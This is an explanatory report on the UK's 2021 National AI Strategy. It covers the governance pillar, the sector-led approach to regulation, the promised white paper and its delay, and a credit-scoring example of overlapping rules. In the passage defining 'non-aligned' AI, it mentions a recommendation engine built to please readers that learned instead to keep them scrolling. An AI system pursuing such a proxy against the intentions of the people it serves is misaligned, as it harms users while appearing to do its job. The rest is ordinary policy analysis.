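# The UK's 2021 National AI Strategy: its plan for governing AI and its statement on the risk of artificial general intelligence

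## What was the National AI Strategy, and what did its governance pillar promise?

The *National AI Strategy* was the UK's first national plan for artificial intelligence (AI). The government's Office for AI published it on 22 September 2021 to guide policy for ten years. Most of the Strategy deals with growth, covering research, skills, computing power, finance and the spread of AI through the economy. The third and last part, "Governing AI effectively", lists ten actions, including a white paper on regulation and a pilot of a national hub for AI standards. In the same part, the government wrote that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously.

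The idea of a strategy came from the AI Council, a group of outside experts that the government set up in 2019 under its AI Sector Deal, a 2018 agreement with the industry worth nearly £1 billion. In January 2021 the Council published a roadmap of 16 recommendations, chiefly that the government should write a national strategy. Ministers launched the strategy on the third day of London Tech Week. The title of the UK Government's press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, broadly reflects the strategy's emphasis.

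Nadine Dorries, then Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, presented the Strategy to Parliament as Command Paper 525. A Command Paper is a document that a minister lays before Parliament, nominally at the sovereign's command. The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper* lists major strategy documents among those published in this form, along with treaties, draft bills and white papers. Erskine May's *Command Papers*, from the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, describes them as generally papers that the government thinks will interest Parliament but that no statute requires it to present. Publication in this form gave the Strategy no legal effect.

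### Three pillars and a definition

The government based the strategy on three assumptions about the coming decade and gave each one a pillar. The first was that progress in AI would depend on people, data, computing power and finance, and that countries would compete for all of them. Pillar 1 therefore covers investment in the "AI ecosystem", which in practice meant postgraduate courses, visas, access to data and a review of the country's computing capacity. The second was that AI would become ordinary in much of the economy, but that some sectors and regions would miss the benefits unless the government acted. Pillar 2 covers the use of AI across sectors and regions, with plans for health, defence and intellectual property. The third was that regulation would have to keep pace with the technology, which is the subject of Pillar 3, the governance pillar.

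The aim of Pillar 3 was for the UK to govern AI in a way that was more trusted and more "pro-innovation" than any other country's. The government took pro-innovation governance to mean rules that support new products while dealing with actual risks and harms, regulators with the skills and flexibility to respond to AI, and companies with the tools to manage the risks themselves. Building trust can conflict with encouraging business, and the two forewords lean towards business. Dorries promised the "most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world" in a sentence that does not mention trust. The Strategy gives no way to measure either claim.

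The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) accepts that no single definition of AI will suit every purpose. It defines AI loosely, as machines that perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", especially when they learn from data how to do them. The government had a separate legal definition under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets it intervene in company takeovers that could harm national security. A footnote explains that legislation needs a clearer definition. The Strategy's examples of AI are modest: spam filters, film and music recommendations, navigation apps and checks on card payments.

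That definition does not distinguish a spam filter from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the government used without defining it. AGI usually means a hypothetical AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. The government also left "non-aligned" undefined. The term describes an AI system whose goals or behaviour do not match what people intend or value, and alignment is the work of making them match. The government's statement concerned AI that is both general and non-aligned, but a system can be one without the other. A narrow system can be non-aligned, such as a recommendation engine that was built to please readers but learned to keep them scrolling, and a general system could, at least in principle, be aligned.

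### The bodies involved

The Office for AI wrote the Strategy and was responsible for delivering it. The Office was a joint unit of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). Its *Showcasing Artificial Intelligence in the United Kingdom* describes its mission as driving "responsible and innovative uptake" of AI, so the same unit was in charge of the governance pillar and of promoting the technology.

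The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was the government's expert body on the trustworthy use of data and AI. The Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI, and had already helped write guidance on AI ethics for public servants in 2019. Two other organisations were involved through technical standards, which are agreed and usually voluntary specifications of good practice for a product or process. The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the national standards body and represents the UK in international standard-setting, and the National Physical Laboratory is the national measurement institute. The government had already set up an initiative with both to increase the UK's role in writing global standards.

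The AI Council met quarterly, and the Office for AI served as its secretariat. The Council advised the government on the Strategy, and the government then expected it to help hold ministers to account for the Strategy's actions, a role in some tension with its advisory one.

Since 2018, the government had preferred to leave AI to regulators. Three of those it named work across the whole economy: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on data protection, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on competition, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission on discrimination and rights. Two others each cover one sector: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial services, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical products. The government also named the communications regulator, Ofcom, as a member of the Digital Regulation Cooperation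 Forum, along with the ICO, CMA and FCA. The forum was a new voluntary group for regulators whose work on digital matters overlaps.

### What a white paper is, and what a strategy binds anyone to

The first of the ten actions was a white paper. UK Parliament's *White Papers* describes these as documents that set out the government's proposals for future legislation, sometimes with a draft bill attached, so that interested people can comment before a final bill reaches Parliament. LexisNexis' *White Paper meaning* adds that a white paper has political weight but no binding force. The National Archives' *Should a document be a Command Paper?* advises departments to keep the words "white paper" out of titles because the term has no formal definition. A white paper therefore need not lead to a law. In the Strategy, the government promised a "national position" on AI regulation and proposals for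 dealing with the risks, but it did not promise a law.

On regulation, the Strategy is mostly a promise to make proposals. It placed no legal duty on companies, regulators or the government itself, and a later government could drop it without repealing anything. In *National AI Strategy*, a commentary published soon after the Strategy, the law firm CMS found it unclear what obligations, if any, would fall on organisations that develop or use AI. CMS also noted that the level of funding was unclear and that most of the commitments had no date. In *Innovation and opportunity*, Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021) read the Strategy primarily as a "signalling" document. Dorries's foreword also describes it as a signal to the world.

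The Strategy has no statutory force, so it can be firmly tested only against its own wording and dates. The ten actions are listed in a box at the end of Pillar 3. Most of the dates are in a "summary of key actions" near the front, which sorts the government's plans into the next three months, the next six months, and the next twelve months and beyond. The two lists do not match line for line, so the table sets the ten actions against the nearest entries in the summary.

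| | Action | Body named to do it | Deadline in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Develop a "pro-innovation national position" on governing and regulating AI and set it out in a white paper | Office for AI | Six months (the action itself has "early 2022") |
| 2 | Publish a roadmap for AI assurance (checking AI systems and reporting on them so that others can judge whether to trust them) and go on developing the field | CDEI | Three months for the roadmap; none for the rest |
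| 3 | Pilot an AI Standards Hub to coordinate British work on global AI standards; explore a toolkit to help organisations take part | None | Six months for the pilot; twelve months and beyond for the toolkit |
| 4 | Continue to help shape international frameworks, norms and standards for AI | None | Twelve months and beyond for work in international bodies; three months for a common approach across government |
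| 5 | Support new capabilities in the trustworthiness, acceptability, adoptability and transparency of AI | National AI Research and Innovation Programme | Twelve months and beyond, in the Pillar 2 column |
| 6 | Publish the approaches that the armed forces' ministry will use when adopting AI | Ministry of Defence | Three months |
| 7 | Develop a cross-government standard for algorithmic transparency (openness about the algorithms that public bodies use) | Central Digital and Data Office | Six months for an analysis; none for the standard |
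| 8 | Update the guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector | Government with the Alan Turing Institute | Twelve months and beyond |
| 9 | Coordinate processes across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks accurately | Office for AI | None in these words; six months to set up "horizon scanning functions" on AI safety |
| 10 | Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks | None | Twelve months and beyond |

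Counting from publication, the three-month deadline fell on 22 December 2021 and the six-month one on 22 March 2022. However, the middle time column in the UK Government's web version reads "next 6-12 months", which would have given officials until September 2022. The trade association techUK (2021) reported six months in its summary on launch day, so the shorter deadline was public from the start. The discrepancy matters for the Standards Hub, the transparency analysis and the work on AI safety, but hardly matters for the white paper, because both versions of action 1 give "early 2022".

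The actions also differ a good deal in how easy it is to tell whether they were missed. Anyone can check whether a roadmap or white paper was published by its deadline. Actions 4, 5, 8 and 10, however, fall wholly or mainly under "twelve months and beyond", which has no end date. Action 8 at least calls for a product, but the other three are promises to continue, support or work with somebody, which a single meeting might satisfy.

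The scope of Action 9 is unclear because the Strategy describes it in two ways. In Pillar 3, the action is to assess long-term risk across government, for example by evaluating government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. In the summary, it is limited to horizon scanning, a systematic watch for early signs of future developments, to increase the government's "awareness of AI safety". A unit that reads the research literature and circulates notes would meet the summary's description but fall well short of the one in Pillar 3. Action 10 also has two wordings. In the box, the task is to learn how to "anticipate and prevent" catastrophic risks, while in the summary it is to learn which public sector actions can "safely advance AI" and mitigate such risks. The press release issued with the Strategy covered the white paper, the Standards Hub and the Turing Institute's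 guidance, but neither of these two actions.

One dated governance promise is not among the ten. The government was to decide within three months what part data protection law should play in governing AI. It had about a month to do this after a consultation closed on 19 November 2021.

### The promise of a plan and of indicators

Ministers foresaw that all this would be difficult to check. In the Strategy's introduction they promised "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage before the end of 2021, although the closing chapter gives the timing only as "in the near future". DCMS's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), the written statement to the House of Commons on launch day, also committed the Office for AI to publishing an "execution and monitoring plan" to track the Strategy's success and the wider impact of AI on the economy, society and government.

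In the closing chapter, the government also promised to publish a set of quantitative indicators, separately and at regular intervals, to be open about its progress and "to hold ourselves to account". It conceded that AI's effects on the economy and society would be hard to define, and it planned to supplement the indicators with feedback from people in the field so that it could change course if any part of the plan fell behind. It did not name any indicators or say when it would publish the first set.

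The UK Government's *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022) was published on 18 July 2022, almost ten months after the Strategy and more than half a year after the date in the introduction. Ministers undertook to update the plan every year. They had no indicators to report and were still "developing appropriate metrics", along with new baseline data on the size of the AI sector. They said they would return to the evidence in later editions. The sector's size is at most a measure for Pillar 1, and is of little use for judging whether a system of governance is trusted.

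The 2022 Action Plan also did not go through the ten actions one by one. It grouped departments' work under broad themes and mixed in projects that the Strategy had not mentioned. The lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, written for the firm Burges Salmon, called it "not straightforward" to match the outcomes to the original actions, though he thought a lot had happened in governance during the year and much of it had led to tangible results. In December 2022 the government added an infographic of the year's achievements to the web page of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). Because it listed only achievements, it left out late or unfinished work, which indicators would have shown.

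## How did the Strategy propose to regulate AI, and why through existing regulators?

In the Strategy, the government defended the UK's existing sector-led regulation of AI, conceded four problems with it, and left the decision on how to regulate AI to the white paper. Under the sector-led approach, existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, and there is no general AI law or AI regulator. The government pointed out that AI is still regulated, because existing law applies to organisations whether or not they use AI.

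### The position of 2018

The policy goes back to a House of Lords inquiry. In *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, published on 16 April 2018, the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". It added that existing sector-specific regulators were best placed to consider how any later regulation would affect their sectors. The government replied on 28 June (UK Parliament, *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). It agreed with the committee, and in the Strategy it quoted both statements as its policy to date.

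The quotation leaves out other things the committee asked for. In the same paragraph, the Lords wanted the Office for AI and the CDEI to identify any gaps where existing regulation might be inadequate. In the next, they warned that the extra burden on regulators "may be substantial" and recommended taking advice from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, on whether regulators had enough resources. They also called for a cross-sector ethical code for AI that could in time become the basis for statutory regulation. The committee was therefore advising the government to wait and prepare, and "at this stage" was an important part of the advice. Its sentence about regulators says who should consider the effects of any new regulation, but does not say that regulators can manage without it.

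In its 2018 reply, the UK Government promised a ministerial working group to identify areas where regulation needed to change. On resources, it did not take up the suggestion about the National Audit Office and pointed instead to a £10 million fund for regulators and the new £9 million CDEI. On the ethical code, it said that many of the issues were "not inherently new or unique" and that AI only amplified them. The 2021 Strategy used the same argument to support its sector-led approach.

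In December 2020, a second Lords committee, which follows up earlier inquiries, restated the 2018 position. *AI in the UK*, by the law firm CMS, headed its account of this with the words "no room for a separate AI regulation".

### The Plan for Digital Regulation

In July 2021, eleven weeks before the Strategy, the UK Government published *Digital Regulation*, a policy paper on how it meant to regulate digital technologies in general, known as the Plan for Digital Regulation. In the foreword, Oliver Dowden, Dorries's predecessor, expected "a deregulatory approach overall", with consumer protections kept. The accompanying press release, the UK Government's *New plan to make Britain global leader in innovation focused digital regulation* (2021), counts self-regulation and codes of conduct as regulatory tools along with statutes.

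The Plan set three principles for officials who design digital rules. They should promote innovation, produce coherent rules that will last, and take account of what other countries are doing. To promote innovation, officials should intervene only where "strictly necessary", try non-regulatory measures such as technical standards first, and keep the burden on business low if they do need rules. Anyone who proposes an AI law would therefore have to show that it is needed. The principle on coherence favours such a law, because policymakers are meant to minimise contradictions, overlaps and gaps between regulatory regimes, and it is hard to see how regulators could do that if each deals with AI separately. The government left the detail on AI to the forthcoming Strategy.

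The Plan admitted that digital businesses were operating "in many cases" without appropriate guardrails, because the existing rules were not written with them in mind. The Strategy repeated this and credited it to the Plan, but changed "in many cases" to "in some instances".

### Three options for the white paper

The government said its work on the white paper would test the 2018 position against alternatives, and it named three main options. It could remove existing regulatory burdens where there was evidence that they held back innovation unnecessarily. It could keep the sector-based approach and make sure regulators had the power to work flexibly within their remits. Or it could add AI-specific principles or rules that applied across sectors, to make regulators more consistent.

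The list is a little odd because its second option is the 2018 position, the policy to which the options are alternatives. A government could also combine the options, for example by cutting a burden in data protection law and adding a cross-sector principle. All three leave existing regulators in charge. The list does not include a single AI law or a new AI regulator, although the government said it would consider "potentially other" options, and the "rules" in the third option could in theory be statutory.

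The wording leans towards the sector approach. The government wrote of "strong reasons why our sector-led approach makes sense", and described the drawbacks as challenges that had emerged. But it also wrote that "now is the time to decide" whether that approach was still right, and asked whether there was a case for more cross-cutting regulation. A company reading this in 2021 could reasonably have guessed the outcome but could not have relied on it. The government eventually chose a mild form of the third option, in which existing regulators would apply principles that had no statutory force.

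### Four arguments for existing regulators

The government gave four arguments for its approach, but did not say whether these were against a single AI law, a set of cross-sector principles, or both. This matters because only the principles were on its list of options.

One argument was that the risks of AI cannot be clearly separated from other risks. Many are existing harms that AI extends, and the technology changes so quickly that the part of a system that counts as AI keeps changing too. This is a serious problem for a single AI law, because companies need to know whether a law covers them before they can comply with it. It is also a problem for principles that apply only to AI, though a vague boundary does less damage in guidance than in a statute with penalties. The argument supports sector regulators less clearly. The obvious remedy for discrimination, for example, is a rule that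 covers every sector, which the UK already has in the Equality Act. The argument is also in tension with an earlier chapter of the Strategy, where the UK Government wrote that a system's autonomy raises questions about liability, fairness and safety "in a way which is distinct to AI", and that such differences require a "unique policy response". Both claims could be true of different harms, but the government did not say which harms each claim covered.

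The government also argued that uses of AI are too varied and complex for cross-cutting legislation to cover. An error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations would be unacceptable in cancer diagnosis. This is right, but the government added that the detail would need to be dealt with use by use "regardless of the overall regulatory approach", which concedes that the variety of uses doesn't settle which approach to choose. A general law can set broad duties and leave the detail to regulators, as cross-sector principles are designed to do, so the argument counts only against a law that tries to specify everything itself.

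The argument from speed is stronger. Regulators had already begun to respond to AI in their sectors, and the government thought that empowering them would be much quicker than agreeing on a regime for the whole economy. The European Union's AI Act supports the view that such a regime takes a long time to agree, since the European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it became law only in 2024. But speed is not a reason to reject principles that ministers can issue without legislation. Existing regulators can also respond quickly only if they have the capacity and the harm is within their remit. The government wrote that "some regulators are leading the way" and that it needed all of them to be able to, and it was still examining their capacity with the Alan Turing Institute.

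Finally, the government pointed out that AI is one change among several, along with mobile working, greater connectivity and the dominance of large platforms, and that its specific effects are hard to isolate. It concluded that regulation should concentrate on risky uses, whatever technology is involved. This argument counts against any instrument that singles out AI, including AI-specific principles, but not against cross-sector principles in general. The government's own Plan for Digital Regulation, published that summer, set out principles for digital technologies across the whole economy.

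So the arguments about boundaries and about other technologies apply to both instruments, though not equally strongly, while those about complexity and speed apply mostly to a single law. The phrase "sector-led" is part of the difficulty, because three of the five regulators in the government's own account of existing regulation work across the whole economy. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute later said, in evidence that UK Parliament published on the 2023 white paper, that the real contrast was between using existing regulators and setting up something new, rather than between sector-specific and cross-sectoral regulation. If he is right, one can make a strong case for using existing regulators without settling whether they should share a common set of rules.

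### Four problems, and the data protection consultation

The four problems that the government acknowledged mostly come from letting each regulator act for itself. Regulators might impose inconsistent or even contradictory requirements, which would put off companies that want to use the same AI system in several sectors. Their mandates might overlap, so that nobody is sure who is responsible and some issues are not dealt with by any regulator. The law firm Clifford Chance warned in *UK aims to become a global AI superpower* (2021) that organisations confused by this overlap may neglect the requirements or fail to comply with them.

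The government's third worry was that AI regulation might be "framed narrowly" around a prominent cross-cutting law such as data protection, when the risks of AI are much broader. Data protection law is an obvious candidate because it applies in every sector, has an active regulator, and includes an article on automated decisions, which general law mostly lacks. But many AI systems use no personal data. For example, a system that controls factory machinery could injure someone without raising any issue for the ICO.

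*Data: a new direction*, a consultation that DCMS opened in September 2021, proposed reforms to the UK's data protection framework, and the Strategy has a page on the parts that concern AI. The proposals included explicitly authorising the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, and clarifying when developers may reuse personal data for research and what "fairness" means in data protection law. The government also asked whether Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which gives people rights over automated decisions, was suitable in its present form. Most of this aimed to clarify or ease the rules for organisations that build or use AI, although one proposal would make public bodies disclose their use of algorithms in decisions. The consultation closed before the white paper was due, so the government was taking views on the data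 protection side of AI before it had a position on AI as a whole. This created some risk of the narrow framing it had warned about.

The remaining problem was that other countries, international organisations and standards bodies were writing rules or specifications for AI, and the government feared that these could overtake the UK's own attempt to regulate AI consistently. The longer the UK took to settle its position, the more likely companies would be to build their systems to those instead.

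### A lender's credit-scoring tool

The government used fairness as its example of overlap, saying that it involves discrimination under the Equality Act, the use of personal data, and sector-specific ideas such as the FCA's guidance on treating customers fairly. It did not work through a case, but one would be a lender that uses an AI tool to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay and refuses everyone below a certain score.

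| Law or rules | Regulator | What they ask of the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010 | Equality and Human Rights Commission | Not to refuse people because of characteristics such as race or sex, and to justify any criterion that puts such a group at a particular disadvantage |
| UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | ICO | To use applicants' data lawfully, fairly and transparently, with safeguards such as human review when software alone makes a significant decision |
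| Financial conduct rules | FCA | To treat customers fairly and check that borrowers can afford to repay |

Suppose the tool never sees an applicant's ethnicity but gives weight to postcode, and it refuses applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. The lender may be able to justify this under equality law if postcode helps to predict default and no less harmful measure would do. To find out, it has to compare outcomes by ethnicity, which is a sensitive category of personal data that a company needs an additional legal basis to use. If the lender lowers the threshold for the group so that approval rates match, it may approve loans that some of those borrowers cannot afford, which the FCA's rules are meant to prevent. The different treatment may itself be discriminatory.

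Cutting burdens would help the lender with part of this. The proposal to authorise the use of sensitive data for detecting bias would make the tool easier to test, which would benefit both applicants and the company. Loosening Article 22 would save the lender the cost of human review, but the people the lender refuses would lose a protection. Even with both changes, the lender would still have to work out how to reconcile the three sets of rules.

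If the government kept the sector approach, the FCA could write guidance on credit scoring, and it knows far more about lending than a general AI regulator would. The ICO could write guidance on automated decisions, and the equality regulator on discrimination. The government relied on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to coordinate this work, but the equality regulator was not a member. A refused applicant might likewise complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service about her treatment or to the ICO about her data, or go to court over discrimination, and each would look mainly at its own part of the decision. In 2018 the Lords had asked the government to make clear where people should take complaints about AI that go beyond the use of data.

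Cross-sector principles come closest to solving the lender's difficulty. If all three regulators had to apply one principle of fairness, they would have a reason to agree on how to measure a disparity between groups and how large a disparity needs explaining. But a principle without legal force could not override the Equality Act or the UK GDPR, and one with legal force would give the lender a fourth set of rules to follow. The argument about blurred boundaries is also strong here, because lenders used statistical scorecards for decades before anyone called them AI. A principle that applies only to AI might cover a refusal by a new tool and miss an identical refusal by an old one.

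### The European Commission's proposal

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had taken a different approach five months before the Strategy. Its *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) proposed one regulation for all member states, with bans on certain practices, specific requirements for "high-risk" systems, and transparency rules for systems that interact with people, recognise emotions, or generate or manipulate content. Credit scoring of individuals was on the high-risk list because, as Bankenverband, the association of German private banks, explained on the day of publication, these systems can decide who has access to money and so can seriously harm people's livelihoods. A lender would therefore have had duties based on the purpose of its tool, whatever the financial regulator thought of it.

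The EU wanted an AI law partly to keep its market of 27 countries together, a motive the UK lacked. According to the opening recital, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, the aim was a "uniform legal framework" that would stop member states from restricting trade in AI with their own rules. The UK's existing regulators, whatever their inconsistencies, did not threaten to divide its market in that way.

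The contrast with sector-led regulation is also weaker in banking than it looks. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2021) understood the EU proposal to build some of the duties on banks into procedures that existing banking law already required. It strongly supported consistent application where a bank's financial soundness was concerned, but invited the EU to consider a separate, independent AI authority for questions of health, safety and fundamental rights. This complicates the British argument, because a sector regulator was suggesting that part of the job might belong to another body. But *A European regulation of credit scoring* (Langenbucher, 2021) found a "troubling lack" of standardised rules for credit scoring agencies in the proposal, which supports the UK government's view that a general law still leaves the detail to be worked out for each use.

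The government wrote little in the Strategy about the EU proposal. It promised to work with partners to shape it and to "prevent divergence and friction". In the same chapter it described leaving the EU as an opportunity to set out its own pro-innovation approach, which conflicts to some extent with preventing divergence. The proposal covered foreign providers that sold AI systems in the EU, so British companies with European customers would have had to follow the Commission's rules in any case. Looking back in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describe the UK's path as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than that of the United States.

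### What commentators made of it in 2021

Lawyers who wrote about the Strategy in the weeks after its launch agreed more on its direction than on what it committed the government to. Inside Privacy's *The UK Government publishes its AI strategy*, a law-firm blog post, called the UK's position on regulation "de minimis" and at odds with that of the EU. Mayer Brown (2021) read the Strategy as expressing the government's view that less regulation would encourage innovation. Simmons & Simmons' *The UK Government publishes its National AI Strategy* (2021) was more careful and treated it as evidence of the approaches under consideration. Clifford Chance, whose reading is closest to the text, was also careful, writing that the question of whether the UK would regulate AI "remains unanswered". It took the references to voluntary standards and cooperation between regulators as possible signs of reluctance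 to introduce a cross-cutting law, and advised businesses to wait for the white paper.

Industry was content with the Strategy's direction but worried that the government had raised the possibility of more cross-cutting regulation. techUK objected that technology-specific rules would be "undesirable and impractical".

Pressure for more regulation came from civil society. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, published *Regulate to innovate* in November 2021, with recommendations for the white paper. The institute accepted that the government's ambition could bring large economic and social benefits, but thought that a safe and innovative AI economy would depend on the right approach to regulation, and that the rapid spread of AI systems posed significant risks. Academics made a similar case at a roundtable that the British Academy,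 the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held with the Office for AI. They agreed that good regulation lets innovators do things that would otherwise be unacceptable. They discussed an exam-grading algorithm that provoked a public backlash because its designers had not considered the context of its use. If they were right, weak rules can make customers lose trust in an industry, and governments do not always have to choose between innovation and regulation.

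Later academic judgement of the sector-led approach was mixed. The 2023 article *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* credits it with several novel initiatives that suited their contexts, but treats the central government's growing emphasis on promoting innovation as a drawback.

The closest the government came to an answer was on launch day, before most of these comments, when Chris Philp, a junior minister at DCMS, said that the national position would keep "regulatory intervention to a minimum" by using existing regulatory structures where possible. Officially, his department had not yet made that choice. He also did not address the Ada Lovelace Institute's point, because minimal intervention is a good aim only if regulation mainly gets in the way. The Plan for Digital Regulation had been more careful, stating that poorly designed rules can dampen innovation but that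 well-designed ones can drive growth and help people to trust the products they use.

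## What became of the promised white paper?

The government published the white paper on 29 March 2023, about a year later than planned. In the meantime it had issued a shorter policy paper that set out most of the same approach, in which existing regulators would apply a common set of principles without a statute requiring them to.

The Strategy had promised the white paper for early 2022, and people outside government worked to that date. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, ran an expert panel during 2021 to inform the government's position. No white paper appeared in early 2022, and on 18 July the government instead issued DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), a 19-page overview of its "emerging approach", with a ten-week call for views that closed on 26 September. In a written statement the same day, UK Parliament's *A pro-innovation approach to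 regulating AI* (2022), ministers promised the white paper "later in the year". The overview gave the date as "late 2022", which the government missed by three months.

### The framework of 2022

DCMS chose a position between a fixed definition of AI and leaving the question entirely to each regulator. It named two characteristics that make AI hard to regulate, and regulators would write more detailed definitions for their own fields. The first characteristic is adaptiveness. A system works partly from patterns it has learned from data, so it can be hard to explain why it produced a particular result. The second is autonomy. A system can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, so it can be hard to say who is responsible. DCMS thought a fixed definition, which the European Commission had proposed, was too coarse for the many uses of AI and could hold back innovation.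 Leaving the question to regulators would have been more flexible, but businesses would not have known what the framework covered, and the courts might have defined AI differently from one sector to another.

This only partly solves the boundary problem. On a literal reading, even the lender's old scorecard has both characteristics and would count as AI, because software fitted its weights to data on past borrowers and it may refuse applicants automatically. The FCA and the ICO might each draw the line elsewhere, and they might not agree with each other.

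DCMS also proposed six principles, which built on those of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Each regulator would decide what a principle such as fairness meant in its sector, and whether, when and how companies had to show that they had followed it. Regulators were to try guidance and voluntary measures first, and to concentrate on high risks rather than "hypothetical" ones. The government's press release, *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation*, describes them as principles that regulators "must apply". That overstates the proposal, because DCMS wrote in the paper that the principles "will not necessarily translate into mandatory obligations".

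DCMS illustrated the benefits with an imaginary start-up that automates customer service with a large language model (an AI system that generates text after training on vast amounts of it). The company wants to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but holds back because it cannot tell what complying with the rules would cost. Under the framework, the regulators in those fields would issue joint, or at least coordinated, guidance, which would help the company plan and cut its legal bills. However, the company would still be subject to each sector's existing law, and the proposal set the regulators no deadline for writing the guidance.

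DCMS saw no need for legislation "at this stage" but would not rule it out, partly because regulators' powers differ. For example, the ICO can fine an organisation that breaks data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine one that breaks equality law. The same principle of fairness would therefore be enforced more strongly in data protection than in equality.

### What the white paper kept and changed

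The UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), kept the two characteristics and the existing regulators. It also kept the principles non-statutory, but reduced them from six to five and rewrote them.

| 2022 policy paper | 2023 white paper | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI safely; make it technically secure and make sure it works as designed | Safety, security and robustness | Two principles merged; the duty to manage risk now covers a system's whole life cycle |
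| Appropriate transparency and explainability | The same | No mention of banning decisions that nobody can explain |
| Fairness | The same | Regulators still interpret it, but now with a list of relevant law, including the Equality Act, data protection law and the FCA's rules |
| Legal persons' responsibility for AI | Accountability and governance | "Clear lines of accountability" in place of a rule that liability must always rest with an identifiable person or company |
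| Routes to redress or contestability | Contestability and redress | An explicit statement that the approach creates no new rights or routes to redress "at this stage" |

Some of this rewriting weakened the text. In 2022 DCMS had suggested that regulators might prohibit unexplainable decisions in some high-risk settings, such as a tribunal where someone has a right to challenge the logic of an accusation. Under the 2023 principle, the level of explainability need only suit the context and the state of the art.

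The bigger changes were in how the government would support the principles. In 2022 it had proposed a small coordination layer, and many respondents to its call for views argued strongly for more. The white paper therefore proposed "central support functions", initially inside government, to monitor the framework, assess risks across the economy, scan for new ones, support schemes for testing products with regulators, educate businesses and the public, and keep the UK's rules compatible with other countries'. Ministers again ruled out a new AI regulator because they thought it would cause "complexity and confusion".

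The government also expected to place a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. A regulator under such a duty must consider the principles but may decide that one of them needs no action. The government would legislate only when parliamentary time allowed, and not at all if monitoring showed that the framework worked without a duty.

This approach combined two of the Strategy's three options. It took the weaker form of one, adding cross-sector principles but no rules, and kept most of another, which left AI to sector regulators. The government pursued the remaining option, removing burdens, mainly through a separate Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which it introduced on the same day as the 2022 policy paper and expected to save businesses about £1 billion.

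### Why it was late

Neither the 2022 policy paper nor the foreword and executive summary of the white paper mentions the missed dates. Political turnover is the most obvious possible explanation for the delay. Boris Johnson announced his resignation as prime minister on 7 July 2022. Liz Truss replaced him on 6 September, and Rishi Sunak replaced her on 25 October. Michelle Donelan took over DCMS from Nadine Dorries when Truss took office, and in February 2023 Sunak put her in charge of the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took responsibility for AI. Chris Philp, Damian Collins and Paul Scully served in turn as the junior minister for digital policy.

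All of this came too late to explain the first missed date, early 2022, because Johnson, Dorries and Philp were in office from the launch of the Strategy until July 2022. The best evidence about that delay is DCMS's admission in the policy paper that it was "still at the early stages" of working out how to put its approach into practice. It had yet to decide whether regulators needed new powers, whether some risks fell outside every regulator's remit, whether the system needed a new body to oversee it, and how to monitor the results. These are most of the hard questions about sector-led regulation, and the Strategy had raised several of them ten months earlier. The paper does not explain why they were still unresolved. Ministers may also have been waiting for the Alan Turing Institute's study of regulators, which came out on the same day, but that is a guess from the dates.

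Ministerial turnover is a better explanation for the delay from late 2022 to March 2023. The call for views closed 20 days after Truss took office, so officials had to present their analysis of the responses to ministers who had not commissioned the exercise. The change of prime minister did interrupt the data protection bill. The government postponed its second reading on 5 September, the day the Conservative Party chose Truss as leader, and replaced the bill with a new version in March 2023. No comparable decision about the white paper is on record, so the effect of turnover on its timing is a reasonable inference.

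Some of the extra time also went into the policy itself. The central functions came out of the call for views. The government adopted a proposal from Sir Patrick Vallance, its chief scientific adviser, for a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies could try out AI products with several regulators at once. His review appeared only in March 2023. There is no evidence that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 held the paper up. The white paper discusses large language models at some length, but DCMS had already used them as examples that July.

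The delay was awkward because the government had warned in the Strategy that other countries' rules might overtake its own. By March 2023 the European Commission's proposed AI Act was almost two years old, and ministers were writing that the UK "needs to act quickly".

### Could the regulators do the job?

The framework depended on regulators having the staff and skills to carry it out. The government had said in the Strategy that it was looking into this with the Alan Turing Institute. The Institute's independent report appeared on 18 July 2022. In one sentence at the end of its press release, the government summarised the report as finding that regulators needed greater coordination to meet the challenge of AI. The press release does not describe how the researchers reached this finding.

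In the policy paper, which does not cite the report, DCMS was franker about skills than about coordination. It acknowledged that some regulators had invested quickly in AI expertise while others lacked it. It suggested that regulators might pool their experts or borrow staff from industry and universities, but committed to neither. In the white paper, the government warned that uneven capacity might lead to inconsistent enforcement, and that a few stronger regulators might stretch their remits to fill gaps, making the system harder to understand. The second risk is easy to miss because those regulators would appear to be doing their job well.

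In February 2024, 19 months after the Institute's report, the government announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI capabilities. Ministers had cited a fund of the same size in 2018.

### The criticisms, and the reply of 2024

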